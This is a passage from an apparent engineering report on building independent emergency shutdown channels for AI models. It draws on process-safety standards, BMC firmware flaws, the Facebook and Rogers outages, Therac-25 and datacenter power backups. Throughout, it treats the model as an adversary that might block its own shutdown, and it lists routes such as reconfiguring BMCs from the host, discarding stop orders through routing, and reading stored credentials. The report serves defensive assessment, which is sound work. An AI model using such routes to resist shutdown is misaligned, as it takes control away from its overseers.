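Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour (one dangerous fault per channel in about 114 years), T is 8,760 hours (one year) and β is 5%. Then λT is 0.00876. The independent part of the last formula is (0.95 × 0.00876)²/3, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The common part is 0.05 × 0.00876/2, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

| Arrangement | PFD | Fails about once in | Gain over one channel |
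|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 demands | none |
| Two channels, independent | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,000 demands | 170-fold |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 demands | 18-fold |
| Three channels, β = 5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,600 demands | 20-fold |

Although only one fault in 20 has a common cause, those faults account for about 90% of the remaining risk. They also reduce the benefit of the second channel from about 170-fold to 18-fold. A third channel barely helps, because the model assumes that a common fault disables every channel. With β at 5%, the gain from adding channels can't exceed 1/β, or 20-fold. Testing more often helps much more than adding a channel. Monthly tests would lower the remaining risk with two channels about 13-fold, because they also reveal common faults sooner.

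If the two channels were independent, their PFD would fall in the SIL 4 range, but after the correction, with β at 5%, it falls in the SIL 3 range. To qualify for a SIL, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for system design and software development.

### Where β comes from

Engineers estimate β from expert judgment, checklists or field data. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, that rates eight features of a system, including separation, similarity, procedures and training, from worst to best. Each rating has a score, and the total divided by 50,000 gives β, which ranges from about 0.1% if every rating is the best to about 30% if every rating is the worst. Procedures carry the most weight, more than separation. A team could therefore install two well-separated channels and lose much of the benefit by having the same technicians service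 both from the same faulty instructions.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. It gives values from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores are not explained, and that improving the system on one or two points may leave β unchanged. This uncertainty matters because, in the example above, two channels would be about 64 times better than one if β were 1%, but less than 10 times better if it were 10%.

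Field data suggest that engineers have underestimated common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived values of β from maintenance records at six petroleum facilities, looking for common causes among hidden dangerous failures of sensors and final elements. Their values were higher than those in the handbook that Norwegian engineers were using. The study did not cover control systems or the SIS's own computers, so it doesn't show how often control and safety logic fail together. Nobody has comparable records for AI stop channels, so any β for one would be a guess.

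### Why β says little about an adversary

Even a perfect estimate of β describes only accidental faults. A β of 5% means that 19 of every 20 of these faults affect only one channel. An agent that wants to block a shutdown has no reason to produce faults in those proportions, and will target a part that both channels depend on whenever it can find and reach one.

Setting β to 100% does not fix the calculation, because the formula then gives λT/2, the figure for a single channel, and λ still counts only accidental faults. The formula also assumes that faults and demands occur independently. But an AI model's own misconduct creates the demand, so the model could interfere with the channel before misbehaving. Regular tests limit how long an accidental fault lasts, but they reveal little about interference that has not happened yet.

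Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, such as a calibration error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several channels to that root cause. Coupling factors include shared software, hardware, staff, procedures, location or interfaces. Engineers can guard against accidents by addressing either the root cause or the coupling factor, and better components reduce root causes. Such components help much less against an AI agent, because the agent creates the root cause itself. Removing coupling factors still helps, because the agent can no longer exploit what the channels shared.

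An engineer can also model known dependencies explicitly. A shared power supply or a common pipe connection then appears as a separate item in the fault tree, and β covers only the remaining dependencies. For an AI stop channel, the list of shared items is more useful than their probabilities, because an assessor could check whether the model can influence each one. In the earlier datacenter example, an assessor would have found the login server this way, even though the stop channel might have received an excellent checklist score for its separate hardware and networks.

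### What the security risk assessment adds

Defenders of the standards can reply that β was never meant to cover attackers, and that IEC 61511 now deals with them separately. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) calls the security risk assessment the most notable change for process safety. Clause 8.2.4 requires the plant to identify the devices at risk, the threats to them, and the consequences and likelihood of an attack. The plant must consider every phase from design to maintenance, decide what further protection it needs, and document its countermeasures. Clause 11.2.12 requires the SIS to have the "necessary resilience" against the risks the assessment identifies.

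The Triton malware of 2017 targeted an SIS at a site in the Middle East, and a good SIL rating offers no protection against that kind of attack. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, argue that the risk of deliberate acts can be assessed, and suggest breaking likelihood down into threats and vulnerabilities. A team of engineers, operators and security staff defines attack scenarios and scores each for severity and likelihood. But Cusimano and Gale acknowledge that no database of frequencies exists for cyberattacks, so the likelihoods are mostly relative to one another. A company can use the scores to decide which weakness to fix first, but can't use them in place of λ or β in the formula.

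Marszal and a colleague developed a method that needs fewer estimates. It starts from the plant's existing list of accident scenarios. For each one, the team asks whether an attacker could both cause the first failure over a network and disable every protection. If so, and if the consequences are serious, the team must either add a protection that no network command can affect, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, or require stronger security for the equipment.

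This test suits an AI stop channel better than a probability does, because it looks for one protection that the adversary can't reach. It also resembles the requirement that every path from the model to the breaker run through the operator. Marszal notes on Kenexis' podcast that an attacker in a plant usually has to compromise two systems, the control system to start the accident and the SIS to block the response. A misbehaving model causes the emergency itself, so it has to defeat only the stop channel.

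Marszal excludes any scenario that starts with human error, such as an operator adding two bags of an ingredient instead of three, because a hacker can't cause that error over a network. A model that writes the operator's instructions might cause it. Before developers could use the method for AI, they would need to treat people who rely on the model's output as reachable by the model too.

The standard's security clauses cover attackers, but they leave the assessment team to choose which threats to consider and to decide what "necessary" means. A team that considered only outside hackers could comply without considering an attack by the system under control.

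### Separate or integrated systems

Because the standard permits some sharing, companies disagree about how much is wise. The 61508 Association distinguishes four designs:

| Design | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No data connection, and often no supplier in common |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation from which engineers program both |
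| Common | The logic hardware that runs both sets of functions |

In *Integrated but separate*, Prew argues for sharing more between control and safety systems. The article is about a product that can run both functions in one controller, made by Prew's employer, ABB. Prew says a combined system saves money on programming tools, spare parts, training and maintenance, and gives staff fuller data about the safety functions, such as how often they trip and what condition the valves are in. Prew also argues that software can keep the two sides apart in the same machine by dividing its memory between them. Operator displays can normally only read from the safety side, and an override works only if someone first enables it by hand at the controller.

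Prew's reliability argument concerns λ more than β. If a controller detects almost all of its own faults and fails safe, few hidden dangerous faults remain for the two functions to share. Prew also claims that running control functions on safety-grade hardware increases integrity more than common failures reduce it. This is plausible for hardware faults, which the manufacturer can catalog and test, but less so for design errors, because a count of known failure modes leaves out the unknown ones.

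Creef's *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems* argues for keeping control and safety systems separate. Creef wrote it for HIMA, a maker of safety systems that competes with the suppliers of integrated ones. According to Creef, control and safety systems from different companies traditionally had no coupling factors, and integration has introduced several. A bug in a shared programming tool, an error in a shared database or a mistake by a shared design team could corrupt both systems. Suppliers respond that independent laboratories certify their products. Creef answers that certification covers the safety system by itself and does not analyze what it shares with the plant's control system, so the plant's owner has to investigate that.

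Both writers had products to sell, but each makes a valid point. The 61508 Association says that buying from different suppliers addresses common causes of failure only implicitly, by assuming that different teams make different mistakes. Suppliers of integrated systems have to address them explicitly, by building in diversity and having it certified, and an explicit argument is easier to check. But the association also finds that cybersecurity risk increases with integration. In the common design, control and safety are in the same security zone, and even in the integrated design, a shared workstation can give an attacker access to both.

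For an AI stop channel, the security argument should weigh more than the cost savings. In a combined controller, independence depends on the software that separates the control and safety functions, and a flaw in that software gives an agent on the control side a way to reach the safety side. OpenAI's Control Room resembles this combined design at its last step, so the developer would need evidence about the whole inference engine, not only the small part that checks permission. Separate hardware gives an assessor less to examine, which is one of the association's reasons for keeping systems apart.

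### How US nuclear rules differ

US nuclear regulators take a less statistical approach. Criterion 24 of their general design criteria allows a shared component only if the protection system still meets its requirements when that component fails. A designer can't satisfy it by calculating that the failure is rare. The criterion also limits connections between the control and protection systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

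IEEE 603 is an engineering standard for reactor safety systems, and US regulations adopted its 1991 edition. It classifies equipment that serves both safety and ordinary functions as safety equipment, much as IEC 61511 does. Where the safety system connects to an ordinary system, an isolation device must stop faults from crossing, and that device is part of the safety system. No credible failure in the ordinary system may prevent the safety system from performing its minimum function. Operators must also have manual controls in the control room that start the protective actions and depend on as little equipment as possible.

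The standard deals directly with the stuck sensor in the storage tank. If a single event can make an ordinary system create a dangerous condition and also disable the main channels that should respond to it, the designers must provide other protection that the event does not affect. IEC 61511 is more flexible. Its 2003 edition let a plant share a device like this sensor if an analysis showed that the overall risk was acceptable. Marszal says that under the current edition, designers who want to share one are expected to prove their case numerically.

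The nuclear approach is easier to adapt to an AI model because it starts from an assumed failure. An assessor could assume that the model controls every component it can reach, then check whether the trip still works. Two limits would have to change. Criterion 24 covers one failed component at a time, but a model could interfere with several at once. "Credible" failures are also normally those that engineers expect from faults and accidents, while the NRC covers deliberate attacks in a separate cybersecurity rule. For a stop channel, the assessor would have to treat a failure as credible whenever the model has a path to cause it, even if it has never happened by accident.

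## Management networks and controllers inside servers

An assessor who assumes that the model controls everything it can reach must decide what that includes. In a datacenter, the hardest component to judge may be one inside the model's own servers, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Nearly every server has this small computer on its main board, and operators can use it to monitor, restart or power off the server remotely. Because the controllers come with the servers, most datacenters can already switch a machine off without relying on the software running on it, at little extra cost.

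### A second computer on the board

A BMC typically has its own processor, memory, storage and sensors, and runs a small version of Linux (Lambert, 2016). It doesn't need the server's main processor or operating system, so it usually keeps working when they crash. It also works when the server is off, because the server's power supply provides a small standby current, separate from the main power. According to SecurityWeek, remote control remains possible as long as the server is plugged in.

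Administrators use the BMC to read temperatures, change startup settings and install firmware, the built-in software that runs a piece of hardware. They send commands through one of two standard interfaces, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), introduced in 1998, or Redfish, introduced in 2015. Redfish uses the same kind of encrypted requests as websites, which makes it easier to write software that manages thousands of servers. Many servers support both, so IPMI's weaknesses remain after a switch to Redfish unless administrators also turn IPMI off.

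The commands usually travel on a separate management network. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft written for NIST, the US standards institute, describes how this network connects the BMCs of an AI datacenter to a "management zone", the group of machines from which administrators run the site. The draft bases this zone on its equivalent in a supercomputer, which also contains the job scheduler, the name lookup service and the system that manages users' identities. The model's work constantly involves the scheduler, so the separate network may lead to a zone that the model already has some contact with. The network's independence then depends on what separates the machines inside that zone.

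### Following a power-off command

Suppose a duty officer wants to switch off a server that no longer responds. The details vary between manufacturers, but the command usually goes through these steps:

1. The officer logs in to a management console, and a login server confirms the officer's identity.
2. The console looks up the address of the server's BMC and sends it a power-off request over the management network.
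3. The BMC checks that the account making the request has permission to give power commands.
4. For an orderly shutdown, the BMC signals the server's operating system, as if someone had briefly pressed the power button, and the operating system closes its programs. For a forced shutdown, the BMC changes the electrical signal that keeps the main power on, and the processors stop.
5. The BMC reads the server's power state and reports it to the console.

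For an emergency channel, the choice in step 4 between an orderly and a forced shutdown matters most. An orderly shutdown protects unsaved work but depends on the operating system to carry it out, and a model with administrator access could prevent that. A forced shutdown does not depend on the operating system. In step 5, the officer relies on the BMC's own report that the command worked, so a separate power meter on the rack would provide better evidence.

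A power-off command is not fail-safe, because the server does not need messages from the BMC to keep running. If the BMC crashes or the management network fails, the model continues to run, whereas a failure of OpenAI's Control Room stops the models it oversees. A BMC's power-off is also easy to reverse. Standby power stays on so that administrators can restart the server remotely, and anyone who gains control of the BMC can do the same. A breaker that cuts the whole supply also turns off the BMC, so the BMC cannot be used to restart the server.

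Large models are harder to shut down completely because they run on many servers. If an operator sent the command to 10,000 servers and it worked 99.9% of the time, about ten would still be running. Guo and Tomlinson note that a single failed machine can set off a cascade that stops weeks of work, so the command would probably still halt a training run. But a copy of the model that answers users' requests may need only one or a few servers, so ten could be enough to keep it running.

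Guo and Tomlinson also recommend software that recovers from hardware failures by restarting the lost tasks. Such software may not distinguish a server that an operator has switched off from one that has broken down, and it could restart the tasks on another machine. To stop the tasks, the operator would have to cancel the job as well, or switch off every server the software could use.

### What the controller shares with the server

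In June 2023 NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on protecting baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC runs independently of the server's operating system (NSA, 2023), but software on the server may still be able to influence it.

A server's main computer and its baseboard management controller (BMC) share a board and a power supply. On most servers they also have a direct connection, through which the operating system can read the BMC's sensors and often change its settings. A person or model with administrator rights on the server may therefore be able to reconfigure the BMC without using the management network. Some manufacturers let customers restrict this connection, so an assessor should check whether the operator has done so.

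Updates can create another path. SoftIron, a server maker that repeats the guidance on its blog, lists four routes for updates: the internet, network storage, removable media and a "local executable", a program run on the server itself. If a server allows updates through a local executable, the machine under control can deliver new software to the device meant to stop it. Signed firmware reduces this risk because the BMC rejects code that its manufacturer has not approved, but approved code can still contain flaws. The guidance recommends checking for updates monthly or quarterly, so the BMC's software may change several times a year, and evidence about an earlier version may no longer apply.

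The networks may also overlap, because on some servers the BMC can use the same network port as the server. NSA and CISA recommend "virtual network separation" for BMC connections, although NSA had rated this kind of shared-link design in 2020 as the less secure option. It may be a sensible minimum for an ordinary business, but a stop channel that relies on it would still share switches and their configuration with the server's network, and an assessor would have to show that the model cannot change either.

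Passwords are a more ordinary weakness. According to CISA (2023), organizations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for BMCs. If administrators use one password for every BMC in a building, anyone who learns it can control them all. Giving each BMC its own password does not solve the problem if the passwords are stored on a system that the model can read.

Different brands of server may also contain the same BMC software. AMI, a US company, supplies firmware to many manufacturers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's security researchers found in a widely used AMI package, including poor handling of credentials and memory errors. From the BMC, the researchers could take control of the server it managed. AMI has since issued fixes. AMI's *The $7 Trillion Control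 Problem* argues that AI infrastructure needs a unified BMC. A common code base would let suppliers fix a flaw once for everyone, but until the fix arrived, the flaw would affect every server that used the code, making it a common cause in the β-factor model.

NVIDIA's team started from the BMC and reached the server. The main risk to a stop channel is movement from the server to the BMC, and the team's findings don't establish that a model on the server could take over its BMC. They do show how much a model would gain if it succeeded. NSA warns that an attacker who controls a BMC can disable security features, alter data on attached disks and spread disruptive instructions across a network, so a model with that control could do much more than block its own shutdown. An assessor should therefore also check whether the BMCs can communicate with one another, because if they can, one compromised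 controller might give access to the rest.

### The flaw in AMI's firmware

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed an authentication bypass in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that let someone get past the login remotely without valid credentials. On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that no BMC flaw had appeared in the catalog before. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a July 16 deadline for applying the manufacturer's remedy or, if there was none, stopping use of the product. The deadline applied to US federal civilian agencies, but not to private AI developers.

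The flaw let an intruder bypass step 3 of the power-off command, which checks who is giving the order. Even if a datacenter had a short list of people allowed to control its BMCs, and an assessor had confirmed every name, the list would not have kept out an intruder who could reach an affected BMC over the network. A list of authorized people therefore doesn't establish who is able to operate a stop channel. Network separation would then have been the main remaining barrier. CISA's listing is evidence that attackers used the flaw, but it doesn't identify them, and nothing connects the attacks to an AI model.

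Official guidance on AI datacenters is still at an early stage, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge a lack of established security standards for them. They rank threats to firmware, including BMC firmware, among the most significant that these sites face, and class autonomous AI agents as potential "insiders" alongside employees and contractors. NIST took comments on their draft until September 25, 2026, and a separate project will cover the systems that manage power and cooling. For finished guidance, operators can use the security overlay for supercomputers that Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published in May, which adapts 60 of NIST's general security controls. The draft's recommendations are mainly about keeping intruders out, so an operator who followed them would have a better-protected BMC but would still need to find out whether a stop order could get through when other systems had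 failed.

### Facebook, October 4, 2021

Two large network failures show how a recovery route can depend on the system it is meant to recover. The first took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for more than seven hours, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. Facebook's engineering account (2021) traces the failure to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its datacenters. An engineer ran a command to measure the backbone's spare capacity, and it disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

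A protective feature then made things worse. Facebook's name servers translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. The feature treats lost contact with the datacenters as a sign of a faulty connection, so a name server that loses contact stops advertising its location to the internet. This works well when one site has a problem, but this time every site lost contact at once. All the name servers stopped advertising their locations and became unreachable, even though they were still running.

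Facebook's engineers could not connect to the datacenters by the normal route, and many of their diagnostic tools failed because they relied on name lookup. The out-of-band network was also down, for reasons Facebook's account does not explain. The company sent engineers to the datacenters, but strict physical security delayed their entry, and the equipment is designed to be difficult to modify even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics adds that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login.

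The engineers also had to restart carefully, because power use at individual datacenters had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They increased the load gradually, using experience from "storm" drills in which they take a whole datacenter or region offline. An AI developer would need a similar restart plan, since staff may hesitate to stop a large cluster if they don't know how to restart it safely.

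Facebook had never held a drill in which its entire backbone failed. After the outage, it promised a review, more testing and a search for ways to simulate such an event. It defended its strict physical security, judging that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. In its post about the outage, it announced no change to the out-of-band network. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, the company said it had nothing to add to the post.

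### Rogers, July 8, 2022

The Canadian telecommunications company Rogers had a longer outage, lasting about 26 hours, from 4:58 a.m. on July 8 to 7:00 a.m. the next day. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent investigation by the consultancy Xona Partners for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, clarified the causes.

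The Rogers outage began when staff removed a filter from some of the company's routers during an upgrade. Without the filter, those routers sent the core routers far more routing information than they could process, and the core routers crashed within minutes. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, its risk algorithm lowered the rating to low for the sixth phase, which included the filter removal, so the change did not need laboratory testing or senior approval. An operator could make the same mistake with a stop channel by treating a series of uneventful software updates as evidence that the next one is safe.

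Rogers's management network, which was meant for repairing its equipment, ran over the same core. When the core failed, staff could not reach the routers remotely or read their error logs, and they took about 14 hours to identify the cause. They had also made several changes that night and at first investigated the wrong one.

Most Rogers staff used the company's own phone and internet services, which were down too. Staff took just over two hours to reach the network operations center. Nearly five hours after the outage began, the company started sending its remote sites SIM cards from competing phone networks so its engineers could talk to one another. Access to the corporate private network did not return for 19 hours.

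Rogers changed much more than Facebook says it did. It built a physically and logically separate management network, with links from other providers so that it can reach equipment when its own network is down. It gave backup SIM cards to everyone on its incident teams, protected its routers against overload, and decided to build a separate core for its wireless service at a planned cost of $261 million. The CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, notes that the company confirmed it had implemented all the measures. Xona Partners considered them satisfactory but recommended drills that go beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. Rogers' earlier drills had not revealed that its staff would be unable to phone each other.

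### Dependencies to look for

Neither Facebook nor Rogers had to stop a machine that was still doing harm. The same kind of failure could be more dangerous for an AI developer, because losing the network does not necessarily stop the computing. Facebook's name servers kept running while nobody could reach them, and a model might also keep running after its operators lost their connection to the datacenter. If remote commands fail, someone has to travel to the building and get inside before they can stop the model. At Rogers, the travel alone took two hours.

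The two outages suggest what an operator should check before relying on a management network:

| Dependency | What happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Facebook's main and out-of-band access failed together; Rogers' management network used the failed core | Does a stop order pass through any equipment that carries the model's traffic? |
| Login | Facebook employees could not use the security login | Will the BMCs accept an order when the usual login server is down? |
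| Name lookup | Many of Facebook's diagnostic tools stopped working | Does the console have its own list of the BMCs' addresses? |
| Door access | Facebook's engineers needed extra time to enter the datacenters | Can authorized staff get in when the company network is down? |
| Staff communications | Rogers' staff relied on the company's own phone and internet service | Can the duty officer reach the site through another provider? |

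If a shutdown channel shares network routing with other traffic, an accidental outage can reveal the dependency by disrupting both. But a model able to change the routing could discard only the stop orders, and the normal flow of other traffic would give operators no sign of a problem.

A backup link from another provider would have helped Rogers' engineers reach their routers, but it also connects the management network to an outside network. A model with internet access, or an account that the link accepts, might be able to enter through it. An AI developer that adds a backup link should give it its own credentials, limit it to the commands needed in an emergency, and include it when assessing what the model can reach.

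## Hardwired interlocks and cutting the power

A stop circuit made only of switches, wires and electromagnets has no network address, password or firmware, so it avoids most of the dependencies that make a server's management controller hard to assess. Factories use such circuits for emergency stops and for interlocks, which keep a machine from running unless some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, has an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens the door.

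### How a hardwired stop works

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. A small current through its coil pulls a contact closed, and the contact carries a separate current. A contactor is a relay built for heavy loads, such as a row of server racks. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit, the coil current holds the contactor closed against a spring. Pressing the emergency-stop button breaks the coil circuit, so the spring opens the contactor and the racks lose power. A cut wire or a failed control supply has the same effect, so the circuit is fail-safe.

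Designers guard against welded contacts by putting two contactors in series and adding small auxiliary contacts that move with the main ones. If either contactor sticks, its auxiliary contact blocks the reset, and the machine can't restart until someone repairs the contactor.

Many large circuit breakers have a shunt trip, a coil that releases the breaker's latch when it receives current. If the wire to that coil breaks, the shutdown button does nothing, and nobody notices until a test or an emergency. An undervoltage release is fail-safe because it opens the breaker when it loses power, but it can also open the breaker during a brief dip in voltage. The red buttons for the two devices look similar, so an assessor has to check which device the button operates.

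The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens on a machine | Closest equivalent for a server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | A breaker opens |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The server saves its work, then a breaker opens |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | An operator cancels the job and the server keeps running |

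The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, because a category 2 stop leaves the machine able to start again. It was not written for servers, but this reasoning applies to them too. A category 1 stop would protect a training run's unsaved work, but it would also give the model some time to act after the stop order. If a developer chose category 1, the button should start a timer relay that sets the delay, so that nothing on the server could extend it.

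### What an inspector can check

Suppose the coil circuit contains a stop button (B), a key switch (S) and a door contact (D), all in series. The coil has current only when all three are closed:

K = B · S · D

Each of the three contacts is either open or closed, so there are eight combinations, and the contactor stays closed in only one of them. A technician can try all eight in a few minutes and trace the wires by eye to confirm that nothing else feeds the coil. A controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Nobody can try them all, so evidence about the controller has to come from analyzing its program and from how its makers developed it.

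An inspection covers the circuit only on the day of the visit, and a drawing may omit a wire that someone added later. A second inspector can find that wire because it is physical, whereas a software update can change a controller's behavior without changing how it looks.

Many modern breakers have a communications module and a motor, so staff can open and close them from a control room. Battery systems and rack power strips often have a network card for the same purpose. Whether this invalidates the argument from inspection depends on how the remote control connects to the circuit. Let N be a contact that the network operates. If N is in series with the button, then K = B · N, and pressing the button cuts the power whatever N does. Someone on the network can at most cause an unwanted stop. If N is in parallel, then K = B + N (with + meaning "or"), and a closed N keeps the power on after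 someone presses the button.

If the button only sends a signal to a small computer that controls the breaker, the shutdown depends on software as well as wiring. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 prohibited this for category 0 emergency stops, which could use only hardwired electromechanical parts and could not depend on electronic logic or a network. The 2005 edition allowed programmable equipment built to safety standards. Compliance with the current standard therefore doesn't show that an emergency stop is free of software.

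Even a correct series circuit protects only until someone resets it, and a network command can close a motorized breaker and restore power. A mechanical lock that holds the breaker open until a person removes it by hand would prevent remote closing.

### What Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

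The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-rays required a much stronger beam, with a metal target and a filter in its path. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if these parts were in the wrong position. AECL left most of these protections out of the Therac-25 and had the software do the checking. The same software then set up the treatment and served as the main protection against a wrong setup.

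In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected a typing mistake on the treatment screen so quickly that the software registered only part of the change. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up for a different one. One patient who should have received about 180 rads got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. A separate flaw caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter that could hold only 256 values regularly returned to zero, and each time it did, the software skipped a safety check.

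The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler error, but there it only blew fuses because the hardware kept the beam from running. AECL had reused parts of the older software. Its years of safe operation were evidence that the code and the interlocks were safe together, but could be mistaken for evidence that the code was sound by itself. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing its stop software's incident-free record when physical barriers had been containing the software's faults.

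AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. After the accidents, the company added a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that could shut the beam off within a single pulse. Hardware could fail too, and someone should find out why a fuse keeps blowing. But hardware had been protecting patients because its faults were mostly different from the software's.

### Separation from the vehicle in US launch rules

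A rocket that veers off course can kill people on the ground, so large rockets carry a flight termination system, which destroys the vehicle or shuts down its engines. Under Part 417 of the US federal regulations for commercial launches, this system had to operate independently of every other system on the vehicle, and no failure elsewhere could degrade it. It could share a component only if the launch operator demonstrated that sharing would not reduce its reliability.

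The rules also covered the trigger. The safety crew needed at least two independent sources of data on the rocket's position, at least one of them independent of the guidance system. If the guidance system lost track of the rocket's position, the crew would not be relying on its data alone. The equivalent for an AI developer would be at least one source of information about the model's activity that doesn't come from the model or the machines it runs on, such as a power meter or a log kept by an outside network provider.

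Part 417 required a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, and its successor, Part 450, keeps that figure for the most dangerous flights. Demonstrating this with complete trials alone would require 2,995 consecutive successes, so operators rely on design analysis and tests of each component.

Unlike a de-energize-to-trip circuit, the usual rocket destruct system needs power and a command to act, because accidentally destroying a healthy rocket is also a disaster. It therefore carries its own batteries. On some newer rockets, an onboard computer makes the decision using its own navigation data. This puts software back into the shutdown channel, but that software is separate from the software that flies the rocket.

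### From the grid to the rack

Cutting a datacenter's power is harder than stopping a machine on a factory floor, because engineers design the whole supply to survive the loss of any one source. Power normally passes through these stages:

1. A high-voltage line from the utility reaches a substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
2. Switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches, distributes the power around the site. Diesel generators connect here, through switches that select between them and the grid.
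3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load from batteries whenever the incoming power falters.
4. Distribution panels send the power to the racks, often by two separate routes so that either can fail.
5. Power supplies in each rack convert it for the processors.

*Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes three arrangements for the third stage. A centralized UPS serves 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) from a bank of batteries. A decentralized design puts many units of 3 to 4 kilowatts each in the racks. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over.

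Suppose a utility disconnects a 30 MW site from the grid to stop a model. The site has five minutes of battery power and 48 hours of generator fuel, and its generators take 15 seconds to start and connect. These round numbers are illustrative but plausible.

| Time after the cut | What happens | Is the model running? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grid power stops, and the servers' own power supplies cover the first few milliseconds | yes |
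| Milliseconds | The UPS carries the racks from its batteries | yes |
| 15 seconds | The generators take over, with 95% of the battery time unused | yes |
| 1 hour | The generators have burned about 8,100 liters of diesel | yes |
| 48 hours | The tanks are empty, unless trucks have refilled them | no |

The fuel figure assumes 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 30,000-liter tanker would buy the site another 3.7 hours. To stop the model sooner, someone has to open the circuit closer to the racks:

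| Where the circuit opens | What can still feed the racks | Time until they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Batteries, then generators | 48 hours or more |
| Grid connection and generators | Batteries | 5 minutes |
| All outputs of a centralized UPS | Nothing | Under a second |
| The same point, with batteries in the racks | The rack batteries | Until they run down |

The final element has to be downstream of the last store of energy, which may be inside the rack, as the last row shows. If a rack has two supply routes, the shutdown channel must open both.

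Some AI sites have no such reserve. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its new AI datacenter in Atlanta relied on a highly dependable grid supply instead of generators and UPS systems for its AI processors. Cutting the grid connection there should stop the processors at once. Other campuses have their own power plants, so a utility has little to disconnect. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose main supply will be on site. When the gas turbines at one small off-grid datacenter in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel generators.

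### When datacenters left the grid

Grid operators have documented several large events like the two that Colgan and colleagues cite. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a transmission line in Northern Virginia out of service. The line's protection worked correctly, but nearby datacenters disconnected themselves in response to the disturbance. According to PJM, which operates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic, 2,970 MW of load disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused a second group of datacenters to disconnect. In all, about 3,800 MW moved to backup generation without warning, the largest such event PJM has seen.

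NERC investigated an event on July 10, 2024, in which about 1,500 MW of datacenter load left the grid in the same way. A failed part on a transmission line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many of the datacenters had controls that count disturbances. After three within a minute, these controls typically move the site to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off and stayed off for hours. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of this load.

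Backup power can last much longer than that. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites Virginia's environmental agency on a substation fire in Loudoun County that left datacenters on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025.

The switchover happens so easily because operators choose cautious thresholds. According to Power Magazine, moving to battery costs them nothing, while a rack that loses power is very expensive. The same designs have spread from campus to campus, so many sites now react together. Regulators consider this a danger to the grid and want datacenters to stay connected through small disturbances. New standards may reduce unplanned switchovers, but they would not make a deliberate cut more effective, because the batteries and generators would still be there.

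These events are good evidence that cutting grid power alone would not shut down most large sites. They do not show that every server kept running, because grid operators measure only how much power a site draws.

### Emergency power-off and the fire in Strasbourg

Many datacenters already have a control meant to cut off power from all these reserves. An emergency power-off (EPO) system is a button, usually near an exit, that disconnects a whole computer room. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters and people at risk of electrocution. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms, but in exchange it requires a means of disconnecting the equipment and the room's dedicated cooling. If the room contains a UPS, the disconnect must also cut the UPS's supply and output and disconnect its batteries from the load. An EPO is therefore much closer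 than a utility's breaker to the final element an AI developer needs.

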